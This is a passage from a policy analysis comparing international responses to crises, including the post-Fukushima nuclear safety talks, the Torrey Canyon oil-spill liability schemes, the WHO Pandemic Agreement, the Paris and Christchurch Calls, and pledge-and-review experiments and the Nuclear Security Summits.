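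The United States, Russia and Canada opposed the amendment in the months before the conference. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* quotes a senior American official's complaint: "You are trying to drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen." The official expected the amendment to divide the parties and distract them from real safety problems. Russia's opposition is harder to explain, because it had wanted compulsory standards in 2011. Diplomats quoted by Swissinfo attributed the alliance, which survived the crisis in Ukraine, to a shared interest in avoiding stricter rules. The United States generated the most nuclear power, and Russia exported the most reactors.

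Opponents also argued that ratification would take too long. Three-quarters of the parties had to approve an amendment before it could enter into force, and a 2005 amendment to another treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft, was still not in force ten years later. But the governments that warned of delay could have shortened it by ratifying early. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear inspectorate, thought some of them opposed the amendment because they could not have got it through their own parliaments (Nasralla, 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

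The inspectorate ENSI explains in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that countries without reactors, and European countries that already had such rules, would have supported Switzerland's proposed amendment, so it might have won a vote. But the United States, China and India could then have declined to ratify it, leaving many of the world's reactors exempt. Switzerland gave way, and on 9 February 2015 a one-day conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus.

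The declaration contains three principles to guide the parties "as appropriate". New plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and to avoid early or large radioactive releases. Operators or regulators should assess existing plants regularly throughout their lifetime, and countries should make any "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account. The parties also agreed to cover these principles in their reports under the convention, starting with the 2017 review meeting.

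Wanner pointed out that the declaration was more specific about large releases and regular assessments than his own amendment. One would expect this if governments accept more detail in a text that does not bind them. However, the qualifications about practicability give a government with old reactors plenty of discretion. Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Wanner as conceding that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In the inspectorate's own English version, the goal "would not have been achieved" without the major nuclear countries, which is a defence of the compromise. France's regulator, which had supported the amendment, was plainly disappointed that the declaration created no new legal obligations.

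### The *Torrey Canyon* and the tanker owners' scheme

The supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall on 18 March 1967. It broke up over the next twelve days, and its cargo of crude oil polluted the coasts of south-west England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The law was unclear about who should pay, and claimants faced long court cases. The British government asked the United Nations shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), to consider new rules.

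Meanwhile, seven oil companies prepared their own scheme, the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). The companies owned much of the oil at sea and ran a significant part of the tanker fleet, but they also needed the independent tanker owners and their mutual insurers. A participating owner whose tanker spilled oil would either remove it or repay governments their reasonable clean-up costs, up to a limit that depended on the ship's tonnage. Nobody had to prove that the owner was at fault. Owners agreed to insure themselves against these claims, and some ports came to demand a TOVALOP certificate before letting a tanker load or unload.

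| Date | Voluntary schemes | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| January 1969 | Companies conclude TOVALOP | Negotiations under way |
| October 1969 | TOVALOP takes full effect with half the world's tanker tonnage | |
| November 1969 | | Governments adopt the Civil Liability Convention |
| 1971 | Cargo owners add a second layer of compensation, CRISTAL | Governments adopt the Fund Convention, also a second layer |
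| June 1975 | | Civil Liability Convention enters into force |
| 1978 | Tanker owners redraft TOVALOP to match the convention | Fund Convention enters into force |
| 1987 | Both schemes raise their limits | |
| May 1996 | | Protocols of 1992 update both treaties |
| February 1997 | TOVALOP and CRISTAL end | |

The treaty, like the scheme, made the shipowner liable without proof of fault, unless the owner proved that an exception applied (IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*). TOVALOP offered compensation throughout the more than five years between the treaty's adoption and its entry into force. By the spring of 1970, TOVALOP covered 80 per cent of tanker tonnage. It remained useful after the treaty took effect in 1975 because the treaty applied only in countries that had joined, and many had not.

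*Celebrating 50 years* (2018), a history by ITOPF, the federation that tanker owners founded to run TOVALOP, describes the two voluntary schemes as the basis for the treaties. The dates do not quite support this, because Britain had asked for new rules before the companies wrote theirs, and CRISTAL came after the Civil Liability Convention. TOVALOP probably did help the negotiators by showing that insurers would cover liability without fault. It may also have made some governments less eager to ratify, since their coasts already had some protection, though the history offers no evidence on that point.

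The 1992 protocols finally made the treaties more generous than the schemes. They raised the limits and covered preventive measures even when no spill followed. TOVALOP's members voted in November 1996 to end it on 20 February 1997. UK P&I Club's *TOVALOP* (1996), a circular from one of the mutual insurers, advised shipowners that ports would now have to ask for the treaty's certificates. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) reported that owners thought the schemes were no longer needed or worth their cost. An insurer quoted in the article was less confident and thought it would take several months and a number of accidents to learn how claims would work.

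### COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, and its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new agreement. The World Health Assembly, where all WHO members sit, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Governments were able to adopt the treaty only because they postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of using them.

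Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of a new virus quickly to develop tests and vaccines. Poorer countries that supplied them wanted an assurance that they would not again be the last to receive the resulting products. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify who must share what, and when a company's obligations begin.

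Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but that month they extended the deadline by a year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes competing proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both want a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases and binding contracts with users. They disagree about where to keep samples and data, the conditions for sharing them and when users owe something in return. Under the African proposal, countries or regions would keep the material, and a manufacturer would have to accept a data agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using it. More than 80 states submitted draft contracts in December 2025. Governments still disagree about whether the annex should include complete contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to negotiate with each company.

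Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September 2026 countries had still not agreed even on the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without agreement, although the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds in January, February and March 2027, before a deadline at the May assembly.

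The delay holds up the whole Pandemic Agreement, because states cannot sign it until the assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force. At the end of November 2026, a year and a half after its adoption, it had no signatories and bound no state. That autumn, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding political declaration on pandemics that welcomed the agreement and called on governments to finish the annex.

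Governments agreed more quickly on narrower changes to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not rejected them.

### What distinguishes the cases

A crisis is plausibly more likely to produce a treaty if governments already have a draft, the treaty only requires them to warn and help one another, and there is little disagreement over who gains and who pays. It may also help if the major powers agree and the industry concerned wants the same rules everywhere. Four cases cannot prove that any of these conditions is necessary, particularly as most of them were present together after Chernobyl.

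| | Chernobyl | Fukushima | *Torrey Canyon* | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Two treaties in five months | Non-binding declaration after almost four years | Treaty adopted after 32 months, in force after eight years | Treaty adopted after five years, not yet open for signature |
| Draft ready beforehand | Yes | Partly, in IAEA standards | No | No |
| Duties limited to notice and aid | Yes | No | No | No |
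| Weak distributive conflict | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Major powers agreed | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Industry wanted uniform rules | Little affected | No, manufacturers had competing interests | Yes | No clear sign |

Having a draft ready seems to affect how fast governments act more than whether they accept an obligation. The 1984 and 1985 guidelines saved months of work after Chernobyl. The Swiss amendment failed even though it was only two sentences long and the IAEA's standards could have supplied the details. The oil negotiators had no draft in March 1967, but they could borrow from treaties on nuclear accidents, which already combined liability without fault, a limit on payments and compulsory insurance.

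Duties to warn and help are easier to agree on. Governments adopted the 1986 conventions within months, but the same governments took eight years to produce a general treaty on reactor safety. The oil treaty shows that costly duties can also become binding. Its costs were easier to divide because insurers could spread them over thousands of ships, each owner's liability was limited, and the Fund Convention made oil importers pay part of them. After Fukushima, the costs would have fallen heavily on countries with old reactors and hardly at all on those asking for the change. In the pandemic talks, many of the countries asking for a guaranteed share of vaccines have few factories, and the companies that would supply them are mostly elsewhere. Distributive conflict comes closest to explaining all four results, although governments still adopted the Pandemic Agreement once they had moved the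 disputed issue into an annex.

The major powers matter less to a treaty when its members can apply its rules to companies from countries that have not joined. The United States never joined the Civil Liability Convention, but countries that did could still demand proof of insurance from any large oil tanker entering their ports, whatever flag it flew. A country cannot impose a similar requirement on a reactor in another country. The Pandemic Agreement falls in between. The United States withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025 and left the WHO a year later, but an American manufacturer could still sign a contract with the WHO if it wanted the samples.

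Industry's attitude therefore matters. Oil companies and tanker owners had already accepted liability without fault in their own scheme, so a treaty with similar terms added little to their costs and spared them from facing a different law in each coastal country. Drug companies may have less reason to want the pandemic annex. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan, speaking for its region in November 2026, acknowledged the view that manufacturers could get the genetic sequences they need anyway. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere was no substitute for timely and lawful access under agreed rules, and that countries would share more readily if they could see what they got in return.

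## Calls signed by governments and companies together

In a multistakeholder call, governments and companies sign a single text. After the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, by contrast, governments negotiated a treaty while the oil companies wrote their own scheme. France launched a multistakeholder call in 2018 after two large cyberattacks and another with New Zealand in 2019 after a killer streamed a massacre on Facebook, and both are old enough to have a track record. It launched a third, on AI, in November 2026.

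### How a call is built

One or two governments normally write the text of a call, settle the wording with the companies whose support they need, and present the result at a summit. Signatories do not ratify it. To join later, a state, city, company or charity tells the organisers it supports the text, and they add its name to a public list.

The Paris Call of 2018 has a single set of principles, so a foreign ministry and a software firm endorse the same text even though they can do very different things to carry it out. The Christchurch Call of 2019 has separate lists of promises for governments, for online platforms and for both together, which makes it easier to tell who has failed to keep which promise.

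The founding governments run the call from their ministries or hand it to a foundation. Neither text includes a procedure for suspending or removing a signatory, so a government or firm that does nothing stays on the list. Critics can embarrass it if they can find out what it has failed to do. The association that oversees the international code for private security companies, by contrast, can expel a member.

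### The Paris Call on cyberspace

In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. The following month NotPetya spread from Ukraine and wiped company networks in many countries, causing damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya. Both attacks relied on a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency.

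In June 2017, a United Nations group of experts from 25 governments failed to agree on a report about how states should behave in cyberspace. They disagreed over how international law applies there, particularly whether a state may take countermeasures or act in self-defence after a cyberattack.

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace on 12 November 2018, almost seventeen months after NotPetya. The date had more to do with the calendar than with the attacks, since Paris was hosting the UN's annual Internet Governance Forum and the first Paris Peace Forum that week. Supporters agree to work together to:

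1. protect people and critical infrastructure from harmful cyber activity;
2. protect the public core of the internet;
3. defend elections against foreign interference;
4. prevent the theft of intellectual property;
5. stop the spread of malicious software and techniques;
6. make digital products and services secure throughout their life;
7. improve everyday security habits, or "cyber hygiene";
8. prevent companies from "hacking back", which means retaliating against an attacker themselves;
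9. promote international norms of responsible behaviour.

Much of this was already familiar to diplomats. Digital Watch's *Macron launches Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* traces it to an earlier UN finding that international law applies to cyberspace and to the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. The principles on secure products and hacking back were less usual because they concern what companies do, whereas the UN's experts had written norms for states. Matsakis, reporting on the launch for Wired, wrote that the document "lacks teeth".

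Signatures came quickly. In Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018), the company counted 370 signatories on the first day, among them 51 governments, including every member of the European Union and 27 of the 29 members of NATO. According to Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*, the call's own website, the supporters now consist of:

| Type of supporter | Number |
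|---|---|
| States | 81 |
| Public authorities and local governments | 36 |
| Civil society organisations and members | 390 |
| Companies and other private bodies | 706 |

The United States and Australia did not sign at first, although Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, did (EM360Tech). The United States and the European Union, as an organisation, joined in November 2021. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea did not sign; two of them had been accused of the attacks that preceded the call.

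In 2020 and 2021, supporters formed six working groups. One argued for giving companies and civil society a larger role in UN talks on cybersecurity, another worked on an index of stability in cyberspace, and a third wrote advice on securing software supply chains. The groups mainly produced reports. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* recommended steps that were fairly basic for a call with hundreds of supporters: defining concrete goals for each group, creating a liaison hub and doing more to reach supporters in Africa and Asia.

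There is little evidence that the Paris Call has changed how any government behaves in cyberspace. The diplomatic deadlock of 2017 ended at the UN in 2021, when two groups that included Russia and China adopted reports by consensus. Companies could comment on one of those negotiations, but only governments could agree to the result.

### Six weeks to the Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Platforms removed millions of copies of the video within a day. Macron and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, presented the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May.

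Jordan Carter, who then ran InternetNZ, which manages New Zealand's internet domain, joined an informal advisory group in early April. He commented on drafts and passed on other groups' concerns. In *Reporting back*, his account of the process, he wrote that he was impressed that diplomats had bridged the distrust between governments and technology companies in only six weeks. Most campaigners had less access. Governments negotiated the text with the large companies and consulted civil society only when it was too late to change it, according to *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (Badiei, 2024). About forty researchers and campaigners met Ardern in Paris the day before the summit. At the summit, two people from civil society, including Carter, sat at the table as observers and could not speak.

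The first signatories of the Christchurch Call were 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Christchurch Call to eliminate terrorist & violent extremist content online* (2019). The companies included Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter. The American government initially declined to sign, citing freedom of expression, but joined in May 2021 under a new president.

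Governments and companies make different promises in the Christchurch Call. Governments promise to counter the causes of extremism, for instance through education and by fighting inequality, and to enforce existing laws against terrorist content. They also promise to encourage responsible news reporting and to "consider appropriate action", which may include regulation, but this last promise does not require them to act.

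The platforms' promises are firmer. They promise to prevent uploads of terrorist and violent extremist content, to remove it immediately and permanently, to act against its spread through livestreaming, and to give users a way to appeal. They also promise to publish regular, measurable reports on what they remove and to review whether their algorithms steer people towards such material. Governments and platforms together promise research, help for smaller services and a way to coordinate their response after an attack. The text sets no deadlines or numerical targets and doesn't define terrorist and violent extremist content.

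### What changed in practice

The clearest result was a change to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017 to share techniques. On the morning of the Paris summit, Ardern asked the companies whether the forum could widen its role, formalise its governance and perhaps coordinate their response to a crisis. In September 2019, at an event that she and Macron led in New York, the founding companies announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own staff, as GIFCT's *About* recounts. It did, and by November 2026 it had 44 member companies.

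The reform left the companies in control. The Internet Society's *Looking the GIFCT in the Mouth* complained that the new structure put them "completely in charge". The operating board still consists of founding companies and others that the members elect each year. Discord and Twitch joined the board in 2026, and Meta, which owns Facebook, chairs it (GIFCT, 2026).

GIFCT also created a crisis protocol modelled on its response to the Christchurch attack. When an attacker or an accomplice has recorded the violence, the board decides whether to activate the protocol. Members can then share hashes of the footage, which are short digital fingerprints of a file. Each company compares new uploads with the hashes and can find copies without anyone circulating the video. After an attack in Montreal in June 2026, for example, GIFCT was already exchanging information with its members when it activated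 the protocol at 5:38 a.m. (GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026)).

The counts below come from the activation list in GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. The last column covers the activation types meant for recordings and similar content made by attackers.

| Year | All activations | Activations for attackers' content |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |
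| 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 28 | 10 |

GIFCT broadened its categories in September 2025, which probably accounts for part of the rise in the total. The figures in the last column are more comparable over time, and they also rose sharply in 2026. The companies are using the procedure, but the figures don't measure how many people saw the footage, which the signatories set out to reduce.

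When a gunman broadcast an attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Twitch, a streaming service owned by Amazon, cut him off within two minutes. Facebook had carried an attacker's broadcast for 17 minutes in 2019. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) describes how copies of the Buffalo video still spread elsewhere. Twitch stopped the original stream, while GIFCT's protocol dealt with the copies, so the faster response is better evidence of improvement at one company than of the protocol's success.

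Supporters of the Christchurch Call have a separate protocol for coordination between governments and companies. They used it after a stabbing attack at a supermarket in New Lynn, Auckland, in 2021, and again during the 2022 occupation of the grounds of New Zealand's parliament, when an alternative media outlet tried to share a conspiracy video that made false claims about the mosque attacks (Witton (2023), in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows*). Governments had agreed to the protocol for emergencies, but within three years they used it when there had been no new terrorist attack.

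### What nobody could check

The promise to examine algorithms has a weaker record. A New Zealand cabinet paper, DPMC's *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), says companies have made substantial efforts to improve their recommendation systems, but that the effects are difficult to understand without independent study. Researchers need sensitive data for that and face legal, ethical and practical obstacles. The call's leaders started a research programme on the subject in 2022 and pledged another $1.3 million for it in November 2023. The cabinet paper also points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, a binding law that gives researchers a legal route to the data.

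Governments mostly reported on their own work. New Zealand and France surveyed the call's supporters about a year and a half after the launch. Canada's account of its work, *The Government of Canada's Contributions to the Christchurch Call 2022-2023*, includes a conference, a video message from Ardern and money for community projects. Canada might well have done similar things without signing the call.

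The most serious attempt at an outside review came from the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a group of more than fifty civil society organisations and individuals that New Zealand and France helped set up. In 2022 it sent surveys to selected signatories and did its own research on whether they were keeping their commitments. Newstalk ZB's *'We weren't encouraged to criticise'* (2024) quotes one reviewer, Milton Mueller, who concluded that India was not honouring its commitments.

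Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, left the network over the handling of the finished assessments. The group's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023) reports that senior officials and company staff objected to them. The network heard that if it published them, some countries would refuse to deal with it and relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". Most members voted to shelve the assessments. The network did issue a general evaluation, *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023), whose summary refers to the call's role as an "influential global convening body".

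This is one side's account, but the incentives it describes are plausible. The reviewers were volunteers with a part-time administrator, and their influence depended on access to the governments they were reviewing. The Christchurch Call did not require signatories to answer their questions or tolerate publication.

Signatories were also free to stop attending meetings. In November 2023 Meta and Google sent nobody to the leaders' summit in Paris, and Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore". Anthropic and OpenAI joined the call at the same summit.

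### From a government office to a foundation

New Zealand's new government, elected in 2023, announced in May 2024 that it would stop funding the call. The secretariat moved to a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, with Ardern as its patron. By July the call included 56 governments and 19 online service providers.

Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the change. She argued that New Zealand's taxpayers should not be the only people with money at stake, and that companies are more likely to take a process seriously if they pay for it. Her own example only partly supports this. Meta had given more than $280 million to its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews its decisions on content, but had carried out only 71 per cent of the board's recommendations. A foundation that relies on companies for money may also hesitate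 to criticise them. Badiei wanted the call's wider community to help choose the foundation's directors, which would give some protection against this.

The foundation has since found other donors. *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, on the Charities Register, shows income of NZ$3.7 million and spending of NZ$2.3 million in the year to March 2025. The Carnegie Corporation, an American philanthropic foundation, gave it a grant to help with the launch in December 2024 and a two-year grant in March 2026. In 2025 the foundation became a partner of ROOST, a non-profit consortium that builds free moderation tools, to help smaller platforms find terrorist content.

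The foundation's chief executive is nonetheless worried. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) wrote in October that many forums in this field had become strained and that attention and money were moving to AI. His foundation is also turning to AI, and plans to benchmark how AI systems respond to potentially harmful conversations.

### Whom a call can reach

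Supporters of these calls point out that companies run the systems in question. A government that wants a video off the internet needs the platforms to act within minutes, and no treaty would have involved them by May 2019. Wolbers adds that democracies cannot easily ban speech that is lawful but repellent, whereas a company can remove it under its own rules. A year after the attack, Carter told the NZ Herald that the call had nudged companies "to do better". The opposition leader Simon Bridges called it "a big talkfest" and said it had achieved nothing, but the reform of GIFCT contradicts that claim.

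The same argument alarms civil liberties groups. They object that a state that cannot lawfully ban a piece of speech should not get the same result by pressuring a private company, whose decision a court may never review. The Internet Governance Project objected in *Our Statement on the Christchurch Process* (2019) that governments had built the process to pressure private platforms, and that the proper target was violence and the groups behind it. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. When a platform removes too much, it can cite what governments asked for, and the governments can answer that the company applied its own rules. Campaigners can at least cite the call when they press its signatories. In November 2020, members of the advisory network publicly asked European governments to respect their Christchurch commitments while they were drafting a binding law on terrorist content.

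Critics also complain that calls leave out whoever caused the crisis, an objection that is much stronger against the Paris Call than the Christchurch Call. Governments that investigated the 2017 attacks attributed them to states that did not sign the Paris Call. A lone gunman carried out the Christchurch attack, and the owners of the platforms he used signed the Christchurch Call. That call does leave out sites with little moderation, such as 4chan and Gab, where extremists moved after losing access to the large platforms.

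The absence of the United States affected the Christchurch Call and the Paris Call differently. In 2019 Facebook, Google and Twitter could promise to change their own services even though the US government did not join. A treaty between states could not have included that promise. Microsoft, Google and Facebook also signed the Paris Call without the US government, but they could not make promises for the National Security Agency.

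## Whether signatories do what they pledge

Nobody has published a record of which signatories kept their promises under the Christchurch Call. Compliance with other pledges is better documented and often appears high, but it is hard to interpret because a government that promises what it already meant to do can keep its promise without changing anything.

Signatories choose whether to sign and often what to promise, which creates a selection problem, since those with the best records may be those that found the promise easy. In their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states comply with most of their treaties largely because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. In Raustiala's terms, such treaties lack depth. The same doubt applies to companies, from chemical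 firms in the industry's Responsible Care programme to AI developers that score well on their voluntary commitments.

Experiments can avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to play a game with or without pledges, so the two groups should start with the same intentions on average.

### Pledges in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested a version of the Paris Agreement's procedure on 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of five. Each had 5 black poker chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red ones worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each member 5 cents. A "catastrophe" that would cost each member €20 was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, and each chip above 50 lowered the probability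 by two percentage points.

These payments give everyone a reason to let the others pay. Once a group has passed 50 chips, one more red chip costs its owner €1. That chip pays each of the five members 5 cents and reduces each one's expected loss by 40 cents (2 per cent of €20). The group gains €2.25 in total, but the owner gets back only 45 cents.

The players agreed on a group target, announced individual pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

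In every version, the average pledge fell short of the target and the average contribution fell short of the pledge. Review led groups to choose higher targets and players to pledge more, but it had much less effect on contributions. Grading before or between the contributions made no significant difference to them. When players knew that grades would come at the end, they contributed 19 per cent more than players without review, and the average probability of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. But with only ten groups in each of these versions, a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (*P* = 0.112).

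Players who pledged little almost always contributed little, but high pledges predicted contributions less reliably. One or two members holding back in the first round usually spoiled a group's result, because the others then contributed less.

In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) got better results from a procedure with the same name. Participants at the University of Auckland played 20 rounds in pairs, changing partners each round. Each player had 12 units of experimental money per round, and every unit contributed returned three-quarters of a unit to each of the two players. In the versions with pledges, each player announced a contribution, and then both voted on the two pledges. If both accepted, the computer carried out the pledges, but if either refused, nobody contributed and each player received a fallback payment.

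In the simplest version, the fallback was 12 units, the same as if neither had contributed. Contributions in that version averaged 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 in the game without pledges, and did not decline over the 20 rounds as they usually do in such games. When the fallback varied at random, contributions were only slightly higher than without pledges. Players earned about 10 per cent more in all three versions with pledges than in the game without them.

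The vote explains much of this. If one player pledges all 12 units, the other pledges 6, and both accept, the generous player earns 13.5 and the other 19.5. If the generous player refuses, they lose 1.5 units and their partner loses 7.5. Because either player can refuse, a player can offer a lot without any risk of exploitation, while a low offer may lose the deal. Nobody can break an accepted pledge, so despite its name, the procedure resembles a treaty that every party must ratify and that is then enforced automatically.

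*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) later compared pledges with and without penalties. The experiment recruited 371 people at the National University of Singapore to play 18 rounds in groups of three. Each chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. Production earned money but also raised the risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's income for the round. The group would do best if each member produced 19.2 units, but purely selfish players would produce 25.8.

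After three rounds, some groups began to make pledges. Members proposed limits on their own production and approved them by majority vote, and each member then decided whether to join the agreement. In some groups, a member who joined and exceeded the pledge paid a penalty for every extra unit. In some groups, members also rated one another, and the member with the best reputation at the end had a tree planted in their name.

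None of this reduced production, which averaged between 23.2 and 24.0 units in all six versions of the game. Yet the agreements would have looked successful if judged only by compliance. Most players joined, and those who did kept their pledges at least 90 per cent of the time, rising to 98 per cent with penalties alone. They managed this by promising very little. Without penalties or ratings, only a third of the pledges were lower than the player's previous production, and in the other versions fewer than a fifth were.

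| | Barrett and Dannenberg | Lippert and Tremewan | Del Ponte and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Response to a low pledge | A bad grade | Either player can refuse the deal | A majority can reject the pledges |
| Response to a broken pledge | A bad grade | None needed, since the computer carries out pledges | A penalty in some versions, for those who joined |
| Effect of the procedure | Contributions up by at most 19 per cent, possibly by chance | Earnings up by about 10 per cent | No change in production |

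The experiments' designs may explain why their results differ. In Auckland, a partner could cancel the deal over a low pledge, while a high pledge was safe. In Singapore, the penalties applied only to promises that players had chosen to make, so players could avoid them by promising little or staying out. In earlier experiments reviewed by Del Ponte and colleagues, penalties raised contributions when they were large enough to make cheating unprofitable and nobody could opt out. Enforcement therefore helps if it covers both what participants promise and whether they join, but governments usually decide both themselves.

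Students playing anonymously for small sums may feel less shame than a president in front of other leaders, so these games could understate the effect of review. They could also overstate it, because players in Magdeburg could see exactly what everyone else had contributed, while real climate pledges come from nearly 200 parties and use different units and base years.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

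Governments tried a pledging system between 2010 and 2016. President Barack Obama invited leaders to Washington in April 2010 to discuss how to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear weapon. Forty-seven countries attended. Summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and 53 countries eventually took part.

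Each Nuclear Security Summit issued a communiqué by consensus. According to *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012), phrases such as "as appropriate" made the first communiqué too vague to track. But leaders also brought "house gifts", specific pledges about their own countries, such as closing a reactor or ratifying a convention. From 2012, groups of countries also offered joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* notes that all 53 countries made a national pledge at one summit or another.

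Completion rates for pledges made at the nuclear security summits are high. A year after the first summit, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that countries had carried out roughly 60 per cent of their national pledges. By February 2012 the figure was about 80 per cent of more than 60 pledges. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) put it at over 90 per cent by the time of the Seoul meeting. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reported that participants had implemented more than three-quarters of the 260 or so pledges from the first three summits.

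Countries also removed or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of weapons-usable material during the summit years, and the number of countries that possessed any fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015. The White House confirmed removals and dilutions at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, and estimated that they involved enough material for over 150 nuclear weapons.

It is hard to say how much of this the pledges caused, because the organisers allowed leaders to bring steps that their countries had "recently completed". Chile shipped out its last 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium shortly before the first summit, and the United Kingdom ratified a convention against nuclear terrorism seven months before the summit, in September 2009. Both appear among the completed pledges. Countries were less reliable when a pledge depended on someone else. The Obama administration promised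 to speed up ratification of two nuclear security treaties, but two years later Congress had still not passed the necessary legislation.

Ukraine is the strongest evidence that the summits had some effect. In 2010 it promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and it finished in March 2012. The pledge was not the only cause, since the United States had agreed in a memorandum to support the work and expected to provide more than $60 million in assistance, including a new research facility. But the next summit gave Ukraine's president a deadline for showing results to other leaders, which probably brought forward removals that American officials had long wanted. One of the sites was a university in Sevastopol, in Crimea, and a delay of two years could have left uranium there when Russia seized the peninsula in 2014.

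The summits also seem to have helped bring a treaty amendment into force. The long-delayed 2005 amendment on protecting nuclear material took effect in May 2016, after many summit countries had pledged to ratify it. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) reports 30 ratifications by summit participants after April 2010, but also 52 by countries that never attended. The summits therefore cannot explain all the ratifications, unless participants persuaded many of the other countries to ratify.

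Most of this evidence comes from the governments themselves. They rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit, although over 90 per cent then submitted reports in their own formats. The number of commitments also depends partly on what is counted. Kutchesfahani and colleagues found more than 935 national commitments over the four summits, far more than the White House's figures suggest, because they drew on everything countries listed in their progress reports. The researchers recorded which countries had joined each gift basket but did not assess whether those countries had carried it out.

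The summits ended in 2016, partly because leaders were tired of them. Laura Holgate, the former chief American negotiator, wrote in the 2018 review that momentum had slowed and that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". She had hoped ministers would keep bringing new pledges to meetings at the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they mostly did not.

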